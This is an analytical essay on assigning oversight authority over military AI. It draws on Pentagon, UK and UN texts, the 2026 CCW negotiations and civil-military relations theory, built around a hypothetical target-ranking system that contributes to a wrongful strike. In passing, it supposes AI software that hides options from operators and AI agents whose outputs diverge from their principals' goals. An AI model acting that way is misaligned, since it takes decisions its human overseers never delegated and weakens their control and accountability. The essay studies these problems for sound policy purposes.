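# Who Should Hold Oversight Authority over Military AI Systems

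## What has to be overseen in military AI, and what present rules say

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, including software that sorts intelligence or ranks possible targets and weapons that select and strike targets themselves. Oversight authority is the recognised power to set rules for such a system, approve it, monitor its use, stop it, or punish its misuse. National directives and United Nations texts call for human judgment or control over military AI, but mostly do not settle who holds that authority. The candidates are operators, commanders, civilian officials, legislatures and the firms that supply the technology.

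A single air strike can involve all of them. Suppose an army headquarters runs software that compares drone footage with intercepted radio traffic and produces a list of likely targets. One morning, the list includes a warehouse on the edge of a town, ranked near the top because the software has scored it as an ammunition store. An operator looks at the footage for about a minute and approves the strike. The week before, a commander decided that the software could propose buildings but not people, and nothing close to a hospital. Defence ministry officials approved the software in the spring, after tests, and the legislature had funded it a year earlier. The firm behind the underlying model updated it ten days ago, which changed how the software scores buildings.

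Suppose the warehouse was sheltering families. A rule requiring "human oversight" leaves it unclear whose judgment is meant. Any of these people satisfies the rule on a loose reading, since the strike depended on a decision by each of them, but perhaps none of them does on a strict reading, because the operator had only a minute to decide, the commander didn't know about the update, and the officials had approved an earlier version of the system.

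### The systems and the chain of command

Most of the argument concerns two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Warships have for decades carried guns that fire on incoming missiles this way. A newer example is a drone that searches an area for vehicles and attacks those that match a stored profile. A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides, though a person who approves every item on a list within seconds may be deciding very little. The warehouse software is a decision-support system.

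General-purpose models, such as language models, complicate oversight because how dangerous they are depends on what they are connected to. Vendors sell them to many kinds of customers, and armed forces adapt them for planning, translation, writing code or summarising intelligence. The same model can draft a supply order in one office and contribute to a target list in another.

The line between weapon and software is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Aurel Sari found a related problem in the definition that UN experts agreed in September 2026, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required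 functional integration, so a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. Without that requirement, Sari argues, a loose network of sensors, analytical software and launchers may qualify as one weapon, and its make-up may change from one engagement to the next. The chair of the talks thought the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, though, target-ranking software could count as part of an autonomous weapon whenever someone links it to one, and as a separate tool the rest of the time.

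In a democracy, authority over all these systems starts with voters, who elect a legislature and, directly or through it, a head of government. In the United States the president commands the armed forces, with the defence secretary next in line. Orders go from them to the senior commanders of each region or function, then down through lower commanders to the operator. Congress passes laws, approves spending and questions officials, but it is outside this chain of command and cannot order a battery to hold its fire. In Britain the ministers at the top sit in Parliament and can lose office if they lose its support, which ties the legislature more closely to the people giving orders.

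The vendor is also outside the chain of command. Only a contract binds it to the defence department, and its engineers do not take military orders, but they may understand the model better than any service member.

### Which humans the national rules name

The best-known requirement is in the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the 2023 version, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That wording doesn't specify how commanders and operators should share this responsibility. US officials have long defended the vagueness of "appropriate" by arguing that the right level differs from weapon to weapon and that judgment over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon. On this view, a commander who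 sends an autonomous drone against a known column of tanks may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires before launch. Civilian officials take part in the senior reviews that some autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. The directive gives Congress and vendors no oversight role.

The directive is also limited to weapon systems, so headquarters software that only ranks targets for a person to work through arguably falls outside it. The warehouse strike might therefore raise no question under the directive.

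British policy reaches further, covering AI across defence, including office tools. The Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024 to put into practice five ethical principles it had adopted in 2022. The principle on responsibility requires the ministry to establish clearly which humans are responsible for an AI system and to define how they exercise control over it throughout its life. JSP 936 also creates the post of Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether a defence organisation's AI work follows the principles. The officer's duty is mainly one of governance, and the ordinary chain of command still determines who may approve a strike.

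The third text is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. Like JSP 936, it covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. States that endorse it accept that military AI belongs within a responsible human chain of command and control, and that the people who use a system or approve its use need enough training to understand its limits. They also accept that senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. The American directive is more exact about who these officials are, assigning its senior review to under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The declaration's "senior officials" could be civilian appointees or generals, which matters a good deal to anyone worried that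 the armed forces might supervise themselves.

### What the United Nations text requires

UN talks have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its drafts show how much small changes in wording affect which human would have oversight.

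The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To secure this, states would operate lethal autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. Those responsible for a weapon's use would have to be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and either someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time or it would have to disable itself. These provisions cover much of the chain of command, and the draft also called for training both operators and their commanders.

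The same draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without intervention by a "human operator". Earlier versions had "user", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. "User" plausibly includes a commander who launches a weapon, while "operator" suggests the person at the controls. The final version has "a human being operating the system". By this definition the warehouse software is not an autonomous weapon, because an operator approved the strike, however briefly. The UN text therefore does not cover systems in which a person routinely approves machine-made recommendations.

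A harder case arises when people choose the target in general terms and the machine picks the particular object. On the closing day, the chair put an interpretation on the record, according to a United Nations transcript. If the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" have themselves picked out a group of targets, such as a particular formation, the choice is theirs. If they have set only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. This test is more useful than most in the debate because it depends on what people actually decided. But it groups planners, decision-makers and those who carry out the attack together as "personnel", so it does not divide the authority among them.

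In the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over word order, and the phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one session, records their reasons. Israel's delegate objected that the old phrase could easily be read as ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. The British delegate wanted to allow controls that are not themselves human acts, provided that human judgment gives effect to the law. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

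When in den Bosch presented the UN report a week after its adoption, he said it included a requirement of control and human judgment, along with measures to put it into effect, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Korean weekly 한겨레21 therefore overstated the change in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) if its report that wording on human control had dropped out of the text means that the requirement has gone. The requirement is weaker, however, because a government can now more easily count a technical limit in the software as "control". Turkey's delegate also put on record that the wording on control and human judgment sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control.

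The text lost some provisions outright. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record of that session, he explained that some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. It matters for oversight because such a duty would have fallen on the people who decide what to buy, whom the rest of the text barely addresses.

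The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, by the Dutch foreign minister's count, 128 states were part of the consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report from the talks narrower than the progress made there, but a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

Those negotiations did not follow. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the plan its officers had prepared, with fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. At the conference a clear majority backed talks on a binding protocol, according to *Russia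 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account that plainly favours a treaty. The majority kept making concessions through the last night. At about two in the morning the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by half past three.

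Early on 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work will run until 2028, and the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the conference left the question of legal force to the expert group's recommendation. Since any one state can block a consensus, a binding rule from this forum looks unlikely before then, and a rule that names the overseer even less likely. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting in September that human control matters but that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods". In practice, every other government also has to decide for itself, for now, who should hold oversight authority.

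### Ten decisions and five powers

The table below lists the decisions made over a system's life. The third column shows who usually holds authority over each one in a country such as the United States, though practice varies.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Whether to acquire the system, and on what contract terms | Civilian officials, with money from the legislature |
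| Adapt | Which data to train it on, what to connect it to, what the operator sees | Vendor and military engineers |
| Test | What counts as good enough, and under which conditions | Military test organisations, often with the vendor |
| Approve for fielding | Whether units may have it, and whether its use would be lawful | Civilian officials and senior officers, on legal advice |
| Set limits of use | Which targets, which area, how long, how many attacks | Commanders, within rules from above |
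| Authorise a mission | Whether to use it here and now | Commander |
| Approve a strike | Whether to attack this target | Operator or commander |
| Update | Whether a changed version needs new tests and a new approval | Vendor and the officials who manage the programme |
| Stop | Whether to abort an attack or withdraw the system | Operator for an attack, commanders and officials for the system |
| Investigate | What went wrong, and who answers for it | Commanders, inspectors, military courts, sometimes the legislature |

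An autonomous weapon removes the separate step of approving a strike. Somebody still has to judge whether an attack is lawful and worth the harm it may cause, so that task moves back to the commander who sets the limits and authorises the mission. A rule that protects only the approval of strikes would therefore have no effect on these weapons.

AI differs most from older weapons, such as artillery shells, in that a vendor can change the model after every official has approved it. The December draft called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. But someone has to judge which modifications are significant, and the people best placed to judge are often those who made the change. In the warehouse case, the update may have looked like routine maintenance.

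The decisions also differ in speed and frequency. Officials may spend years on a single purchase, while an operator may face hundreds of strike approvals in a week, with only seconds for some of them. A single body is unlikely to oversee both kinds of decision well.

An overseer may hold any of five powers over each decision. The first is to set rules in advance for what others may do, as a legislature does by statute and a commander does by drawing a boundary on a map. A vendor also does this when its usage policy forbids certain uses of its model, and the US defence department and the AI firm Anthropic had a dispute over such restrictions in 2026. The second power is to approve, which means that nothing proceeds without the overseer's consent. The third is to watch, which means having a right to information through logs, test results or a seat in the operations room. The fourth is to stop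 an attack or a whole programme. The fifth is to punish afterwards, by court martial, dismissal, a budget cut or the loss of a contract.

Governments assign these powers separately, although people often speak of "oversight" as if it were a single power, and some combinations work badly. An operator who can stop an attack has no good way to know when to do so if the screen hides how uncertain the software's output is. Officials who approve a system and then receive no reports from the field are relying on a guess about how units will use it. A legislative committee that can read everything but lacks the votes to cut funds or change the law can do little more than embarrass people. Anyone checking whether a government has really assigned oversight authority can ask who holds each power over each of the ten decisions. Gaps are common and some do no harm, but it is more worrying when nobody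 has the power to stop a weapon already in flight.

### Control at the design stage or at the moment of use

Much of the disagreement in Geneva was about which of these decisions matter most. One school holds that humans should exercise control mainly at the design stage. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* provides much of the material for that case, although the article itself spreads control among designers, commanders and operators over a system's whole life and gives commanders a crucial role.

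The argument is roughly that whoever selects the training data determines what the system will treat as a target, and unrepresentative data can make it misidentify targets systematically, in every unit that uses it. Whoever designs the interface determines what the operator can notice. These matters are fixed before the operator gets involved. The operator is also the weakest point in the process, since people get tired, defer to machines and cannot keep up with machine speed. The Just Security article concludes that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved. On this view, the effort should go into the earlier stages, with lawyers working alongside engineers from the start.

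Several governments take a similar position. In the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation as points where humans exercise judgment without supervising the weapon throughout. The British delegate warned that a narrow focus on one moment would miss a category of governance. Singapore's delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing missiles that arrive within seconds, arguing that no one could intervene meaningfully in that time and that demanding it would contradict the idea of autonomy.

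The reply is that designers cannot foresee the situations in which a system will be used. The Just Security article acknowledges that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Sari's point about networks strengthens this reply. If the combination of sensors, software and launchers changes with the circumstances, a reviewer at the design stage never sees the weapon that units will use.

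The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors the law of war, told the delegates that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The British delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as one source of such duties. It requires people to weigh the expected effects of an attack against the military advantage they anticipate. An engineer cannot do that weighing two years ahead, because they cannot know what military advantage destroying a particular warehouse will bring on the day of the attack, or who will have moved into it by then.

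In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) therefore asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for a rule limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature". A tank is always such an objective, whereas a house is a military objective only while troops are using it. A designer can build a system that recognises tanks fairly reliably, but somebody has to find out at the time whether soldiers are still in the house.

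The two camps disagree less than their dispute over word order suggests. The ICRC accepts that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, and hardly anyone on the other side claims that good design makes a commander unnecessary. They still disagree about whether someone must be able to act on a judgment after launch. One proposal would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the system operates. Singapore's objection is convincing for missile defence, where the engagement is over in seconds and little besides missiles is likely to be in the sky. It is much less convincing for a drone that circles a town for six hours, during which civilians may come and go. A sensible rule would probably make the required power to stop the weapon depend on how long it operates and how quickly its surroundings change, and a commander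 could set that requirement before launch.

Spreading control over a system's whole life makes it harder to assign responsibility, a problem its defenders tend to pass over. If a dozen people each contributed a judgment, each can blame the others. Panama's delegate gave this as a reason to keep human control in the text, since someone has to be able to determine who is legally responsible after a war crime. The Just Security article partly addresses the problem by urging states to specify who exercises judgment, when and where. But some of the judgments it counts as human control come from software developers, many of whom work for vendors and hold no recognised authority. The engineer who retuned the scoring of buildings had more influence on the warehouse strike than the operator who approved it. Unless an official had to sign off on the retuning, nobody with authority over the system decided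 on it.

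## Tests for a fit overseer, drawn from civil-military relations

The engineer who retuned the scoring of buildings in the warehouse example had influence without authority. Scholars of civil-military relations, the study of how societies control their armed forces, have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. Elected leaders hand the use of force to officers who understand it better than they do. A force strong enough to defeat foreign enemies can also overthrow the government that pays for it, or do less severe harm by draining the budget, pressing for wars the public doesn't want, or departing from its orders. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this the "civil-military problematique" in a 1996 article. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) still treats it as the field's central concern.

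Coups are unlikely in established democracies, so the historian Richard Kohn proposed a different test of civilian control there, which is whether civilians can frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice. *Agency Theory*, a paper on Feaver's work from the South African organisation ACCORD, quotes this passage. Kohn was writing in 1997 about generals and ministers, but target-ranking software also frames alternatives. By his standard, a minister or a commander can keep the final say over such a system and still have lost much of the control.

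### Leaving war to the professionals

Most later writers argue with Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which describes two ways of controlling an army. Under subjective control, a civilian group, such as a party, a social class or one branch of government, increases its power over the officers until they share its outlook. Huntington distrusted this because civilians disagree among themselves, so a group that gains control takes it from the others. Under objective control, civilians decide when to fight and for what, and officers plan and run the operations. Officers get autonomy in their field and in return stay out of politics. Huntington thought this would make the armed forces both politically weak and militarily strong.

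Under objective control, ministers would decide whether to buy an AI targeting system, and officers would choose its settings, limits of use and targets. This is appealing because officers have knowledge of the battlefield that most ministers lack.

But operational choices often contain political ones. Kohn objected that although objective control may keep soldiers out of politics, it also reduces civilian control over military affairs. Suppose an officer lowers the threshold score from 90 to 70 for the warehouse software to list a building as a target. The list gets longer and contains more mistakes. How many mistaken strikes a country will tolerate is a political question, even though the change looks technical, and under objective control the officer doesn't have to tell any civilian about it.

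*Agency Theory* points out that Huntington's argument is also close to circular, because it explains civilian control by military professionalism and then defines a professional officer partly as one who submits to civilian control. Brooks (2020) argues in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* that officers who believe professionals are apolitical by definition may not notice when their own actions have political effects. In surveys of veterans who had served at high levels, the share who thought it appropriate for an officer to leave in protest at an "unwise" order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent in 2013. In the 2013 survey, 23 percent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court martial. These opinions come mostly from people who no longer command anyone, so they are weak evidence about what serving officers do, but they suggest that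 deference to civilians is less automatic than Huntington assumed.

Brooks also found that Huntington's norms weaken civilian leaders' control of military activity, and that they help armed forces win battles while damaging strategy. In the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, for example, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large troop increase. Ten years later he said that fewer troops might have been better, but that as a "technician" he had needed more to reach his operational objectives. A targeting cell that measures its success by the number of strikes could go wrong in the same way, with better software making it faster at a task that no longer serves the war's purpose. Brooks does credit the norms with a baseline of nonpartisanship and a high standard of tactical skill.

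The sociologist Morris Janowitz offered the main early alternative in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the line between war and peace was fading and that armies were becoming "constabulary" forces, which would need politically aware officers who had absorbed many of their society's values. Education and a sense of honour would then keep these officers in check. This idea is relevant to military AI because shared values can still guide operators when no inspector is present. But Feaver objects, persuasively, that Janowitz adds little to Huntington on how civilian institutions control the military from day to day, since both rely in the end on officers' willingness to submit. Officials overseeing military AI would still need a way to check whether operators really look at the footage before approving a strike.

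### Civilians who keep asking questions

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) rejected the division of labour altogether. Cohen studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, wartime leaders who questioned their generals closely, sometimes about tactics and equipment, and replaced those whose answers did not satisfy them. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word.

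All four leaders were exceptional and are famous for winning, so their success doesn't show that an average defence minister would do well with the same freedom. President Lyndon Johnson is the usual counterexample. *About Face* (Swain, 2014) recounts that Johnson imposed restrictive rules on the generals in Vietnam and sometimes picked the bombing targets himself, which soured civil-military relations for years. Cohen answered that Johnson's civilians fussed over targets but asked too little about the strategy as a whole. That seems right, though it leaves ordinary politicians to work out which questions matter.

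Military Strategy Magazine has suggested that AI-enhanced analysis may alter the unequal dialogue. One likely reason is that a general can defend their own reasoning under questioning but cannot explain why a model gave a warehouse a high score. Civilians then have to question the people who trained, tested and updated the model, some of whom work for a firm. A civilian who wants to copy Churchill will need staff who can understand the answers.

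### Principals, agents and the right to be wrong

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) gives the most usable account of day-to-day civilian control. It borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and knows more about it than the principal does. Civilians are the principals and the armed forces are the agents. An agent "works" when it does what the principal wants and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences instead, so a general who fights energetically for an aim that the president has rejected is shirking.

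*Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner at a garage. The owner cannot tell what is wrong with the car, and the mechanic earns more from the expensive repair. Officers likewise have reasons to exaggerate a threat or the cost of a mission they would rather avoid. Feaver assumed that they want honour, want to be left alone, and want policies that give them overwhelming superiority and don't risk their lives needlessly.

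*Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (Wood, 2026) applies the same suspicion to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. If each chief wants a bigger budget, the army's chief will recommend destroying a target with artillery and infantry even when a cruise missile would be cheaper. A service that has staked money and careers on an AI targeting system has a similar incentive to say the system works.

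In Feaver's account, civilians want both protection from enemies and continued political control. An army that wins but makes the key decisions itself gives them only the protection. For Feaver, political control includes the right of civilians to choose which decisions they will make and which they will leave to the military. AI can erode that right without anyone intending it. If a new version of the warehouse software starts hiding low-ranked buildings from the operator, the software now makes a decision that no civilian, and perhaps no officer, chose to delegate.

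Feaver also claimed that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". Officers may argue as hard as they like against a foolish plan, but if they lose the argument they should carry it out, because the republic is better served by "foolish working than by enlightened shirking". This right covers bad judgment but not unlawful orders, which an officer must refuse. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, draws a related distinction between breaking a norm of civil-military relations and breaking the criminal law. Both threaten civilian supremacy, but for different reasons and with different consequences.

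If civilian leaders have a right to be wrong, engineers may not secretly override their rules for an AI system, even to make it safer. Suppose military engineers think the ministry's rules for a drone are too permissive and quietly tune it to hold back more often. The town below may be safer, but the engineers have taken a decision that belonged to the ministry, and the next team to tune the system in secret may have worse motives. Under Feaver's view, the engineers should object openly and, if they lose, either comply or leave. Some readers will think this is too much to ask when lives are at stake, and their answer probably depends on how much they trust elected leaders.

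For monitoring, Feaver listed six tools, from mild to intrusive:

- Civilians can restrict what they delegate in the first place, for instance through rules of engagement.
- They can offer a bargain in which an agent that performs well gets lighter supervision.
- They can choose the right people for senior posts.
- They can rely on "fire alarms", meaning third parties such as journalists, think tanks or a rival service that raise a complaint.
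- They can run "police patrols", meaning regular audits, inspections and required reports. Both of these last terms come from research on how legislatures watch government agencies.
- They can take back the authority they gave.

Feaver's tools aren't strictly ordered by intrusiveness, since tight limits on delegation can constrain an agent closely. Some of them also work less well for AI. A fire alarm, for example, depends on an outsider noticing a problem, and an outsider can see a destroyed warehouse but not the scoring rule that put it on the target list.

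Feaver's punishments include closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement, military justice and public rebuke. Unlike most economists before him, he did not assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it, and he had good reason. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, examined two cases in which they saw little doubt that a commander had been insubordinate: General Douglas MacArthur's defiance of President Harry Truman during the Korean War, and General Colin Powell's successful resistance in 1992 and 1993 to Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell served out his term. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Clinton's uneasy relationship with the armed forces made punishment unlikely, and Powell was popular and politically skilled.

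Critics say that Feaver's model makes officers too calculating. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that each American service interprets vague instructions through its own culture, so the same order may produce different conduct in the navy and the army. This is a serious objection if the model is meant to predict behaviour. Feaver had allowed for honour among the agent's preferences, but conceded in 2025 that the earlier work had been right enough in theory and perhaps less so in practice. The model also assumes that the army accepts civilians' right to punish it, which Feaver thought limited its use in countries prone to coups. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that regional bodies such as the African Union can supply some of the monitoring and punishment that a weak government cannot.

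The principal may also be divided. *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (Huntington 1956) argues that the American constitution obstructs civilian control, despite its reputation for securing it. Later scholars made this more precise by predicting that an agent with two quarrelling masters will play them off against each other and gain freedom. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly 2024) tested the prediction on three disputes between president and Congress that involved the US Air Force, and found that it did not reliably hold. In one, the air force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft and had the Obama administration's support, but Congress blocked the plan. In another, it wanted to keep space operations for itself, and Congress at first resisted a separate Space Force, but the president's proposal eventually prevailed. Three cases from one service cannot settle the matter, but they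 weaken the claim that giving a second body authority over military AI must leave the armed forces freer.

### A formula for compliance

A simplified form of Feaver's model fits on one line. An agent complies when

p × C ≥ S

where S is what the agent gains by shirking, C is the cost of the punishment to the agent, and p is the chance that somebody detects the shirking and punishes it.

Suppose a unit's operators must compare each proposed target with recent footage before approving a strike. Skipping the check saves effort and pleases a commander who wants results. If that gain is worth S = 10 and the punishment for skipping is C = 40, in arbitrary units, operators will do the check when the probability of punishment, p, is at least 10/40, or 0.25.

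Suppose the unit makes 100 such decisions a week and reviewers examine 50 of them. When reviewers find a skipped check, they can trace it to a responsible person in 80 percent of cases. The probability of punishment is then p = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expected punishment is 0.4 × 40 = 16. This exceeds the gain of 10 from skipping the check, so operators comply.

Now suppose the unit gets software that proposes targets ten times as fast, but nobody hires more reviewers. The reviewers still examine 50 decisions, but out of 1,000, so p = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the expected punishment falls to 1.6. To restore compliance through harsher punishment alone, C would have to rise to 10/0.04 = 250, more than six times the old penalty. A reprimand would have to become something like a prison sentence. Superiors would hesitate to impose that for a shortcut everyone in the unit takes, which would lower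 p again.

Both cases assume that officials punish every shirker reviewers identify. If they punish only half of them, as the contrast between MacArthur and Powell suggests they might, p in the slower unit drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and skipping the check becomes worthwhile even there.

Complete logs are the usual remedy. Suppose the system records every decision, including what the operator had on screen and for how long. If the reviewers still read only 50 records, p rises only from 0.04 to 0.05, even if the logs let them trace blame every time. Logs matter much more if they help reviewers find more of the skipped checks. At the old tracing rate of 80 percent, the reviewers would have to examine about 313 of the 1,000 decisions to bring p back to 0.25. Screening software could also direct them to suspicious records, such as approvals that took two seconds. If 50 well-chosen reviews caught 40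 percent of the skipped checks, p would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is enough.

Even a full review fails when nobody can establish who was responsible, and in the warehouse case everyone involved could blame someone else. If investigators can establish responsibility in only 20 percent of cases, reading all 1,000 records gives p = 0.2 and an expected punishment of 8, which is less than the gain. Spending money on deciding in advance who is responsible for what may therefore do more good than spending it on storage.

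Agents also react to surveillance. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argued that as new technology lets civilians see more and officers feel they are losing autonomy, the two sides will bargain more over how many resources a president commits to a crisis. With military AI, officers might similarly accept complete logging but insist on looser rules of engagement in exchange.

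The formula has limits beyond its invented numbers. It treats compliance as a choice, but a tired operator who trusts the screen may not be choosing anything, and no penalty deters people from mistakes they don't know they are making. Applying it also requires a clear account of what the principal wanted. If the commander set a pace of one target a minute, an operator who spends a minute on each is following instructions, and any shirking happened higher up.

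### Software that cannot be punished, and firms that can

An AI system only partly fits the role of the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) puts it in that role for civilian administration, where officials delegate tasks to a system whose workings they cannot directly observe and whose outputs may diverge from their goals. But the system has no intentions, and the divergence comes from biased training data, errors in the model's specification or badly defined objectives. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that incentives such as financial reward may fail to change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and that the agent may itself delegate to others, which lengthens the chain of delegation.

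In the formula, C is zero for the software, and no amount of monitoring makes up for that. Developers can retrain a model and an armed force can withdraw it. Either step may fix the problem, but both are more like repairing a faulty rifle than disciplining a soldier. The compliance model applies to the people and firms around the system, who can lose careers, liberty or revenue. An arrangement that holds only "the algorithm" responsible therefore removes deterrence altogether.

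Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) examined what happens when states buy military services from private companies. Avant separated three aspects of control: whether a force is effective, who decides on its use, and whether its conduct fits wider social values such as respect for the law of war. Outsourcing can make a force more effective while also changing who makes the decisions. Avant found that outsourcing in the United States tended to strengthen the executive relative to Congress, because legislators could see less of a contract than of a troop deployment.

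The best reply to such worries is that the alternative may be worse. Fahn and Hadjer (2014) built a formal model of a state that can carry out a task on a military mission itself, hire a private firm or stay out. They found that hiring can be optimal even when the firm will do a worse job. Avant also accepted that capable states keep more control than weak ones, so losing control isn't inevitable.

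Avant's firms mostly supplied people, such as guards and trainers, who had to work in person where an officer could watch them. A firm that supplies a model can shape thousands of decisions from a distance. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the danger as a split between accountability and control, in which the state remains legally accountable for military action while systems the supplier controls come to set the operational limits in practice. A person may be "in the loop" throughout and still work within limits that no public official set.

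### Why cheaper prediction makes judgment scarcer

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes the human part of war more important. They reasoned that when one input to a task gets cheaper, the inputs used with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raised the demand for ink. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which means filling in missing information from data. A decision also needs good data, judgment about what matters, and an action, so these become more valuable. The choice of a human overseer would matter less if machines soon made all the relevant judgments better than people.

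*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, uses an everyday example to separate prediction from judgment. A machine may predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella. In the warehouse case, the software predicts that the building is probably an ammunition store, and a person must judge whether destroying it is worth the chance that families are inside. Software that finds ten times as many likely stores creates ten times as many of those judgments.

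Companies such as Amazon and FedEx have done well with AI because they gathered plenty of data and knew what they wanted from it. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide and deceive, and governments often disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected AI-enabled conflict to bring friction and lasting controversy. In an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they had already called human judgment a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength, since an enemy has good reason to attack whatever its opponent most depends on.

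Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI erodes the judgment it makes more necessary. They start from what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Commanders acquire this skill through practice and keep it through experience. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, takes away the practice. When many headquarters consult the same model, they also lose the differences of view that might have exposed its mistakes. Their argument is conceptual and rests more on Clausewitz than on measurement, but it is compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's, since the demand for judgment may rise while the supply falls.

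Prediction and judgment have also become harder to separate. The separation works well for software that returns a probability, but general-purpose models can draft a whole plan, and a plan already contains choices about which risks are worth taking. An officer who accepts the plan also accepts value judgments that came partly from how people elsewhere trained and instructed the model. So an overseer has to examine the value judgments in the system's plans as well as how often the system is right.

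### The five tests

No single theory gives a complete standard for an overseer. Huntington wrote most about expertise, Cohen about questioning, and Feaver about detection and punishment. Together, their theories support five tests that anyone assigning authority over military AI can apply to an operator, ministry, parliament or firm.

| Test | Question about the overseer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
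| Legitimacy | Does its authority come from voters through law, and can somebody remove it? | Its claim rests only on expertise, ownership or a contract |
| Knowledge | Does it understand how the system behaves and what the operation is for? | It sees only summaries written by the people it oversees |
| Time | Can it examine a decision before the harm is done, or soon enough afterwards to matter? | Decisions arrive faster than anyone can look at them |
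| Independence | Can it reach an unwelcome conclusion without paying for it? | Its budget, promotions or revenue depend on approval |
| Power to enforce | Can it stop or punish, and would it? | Its past findings changed nothing |

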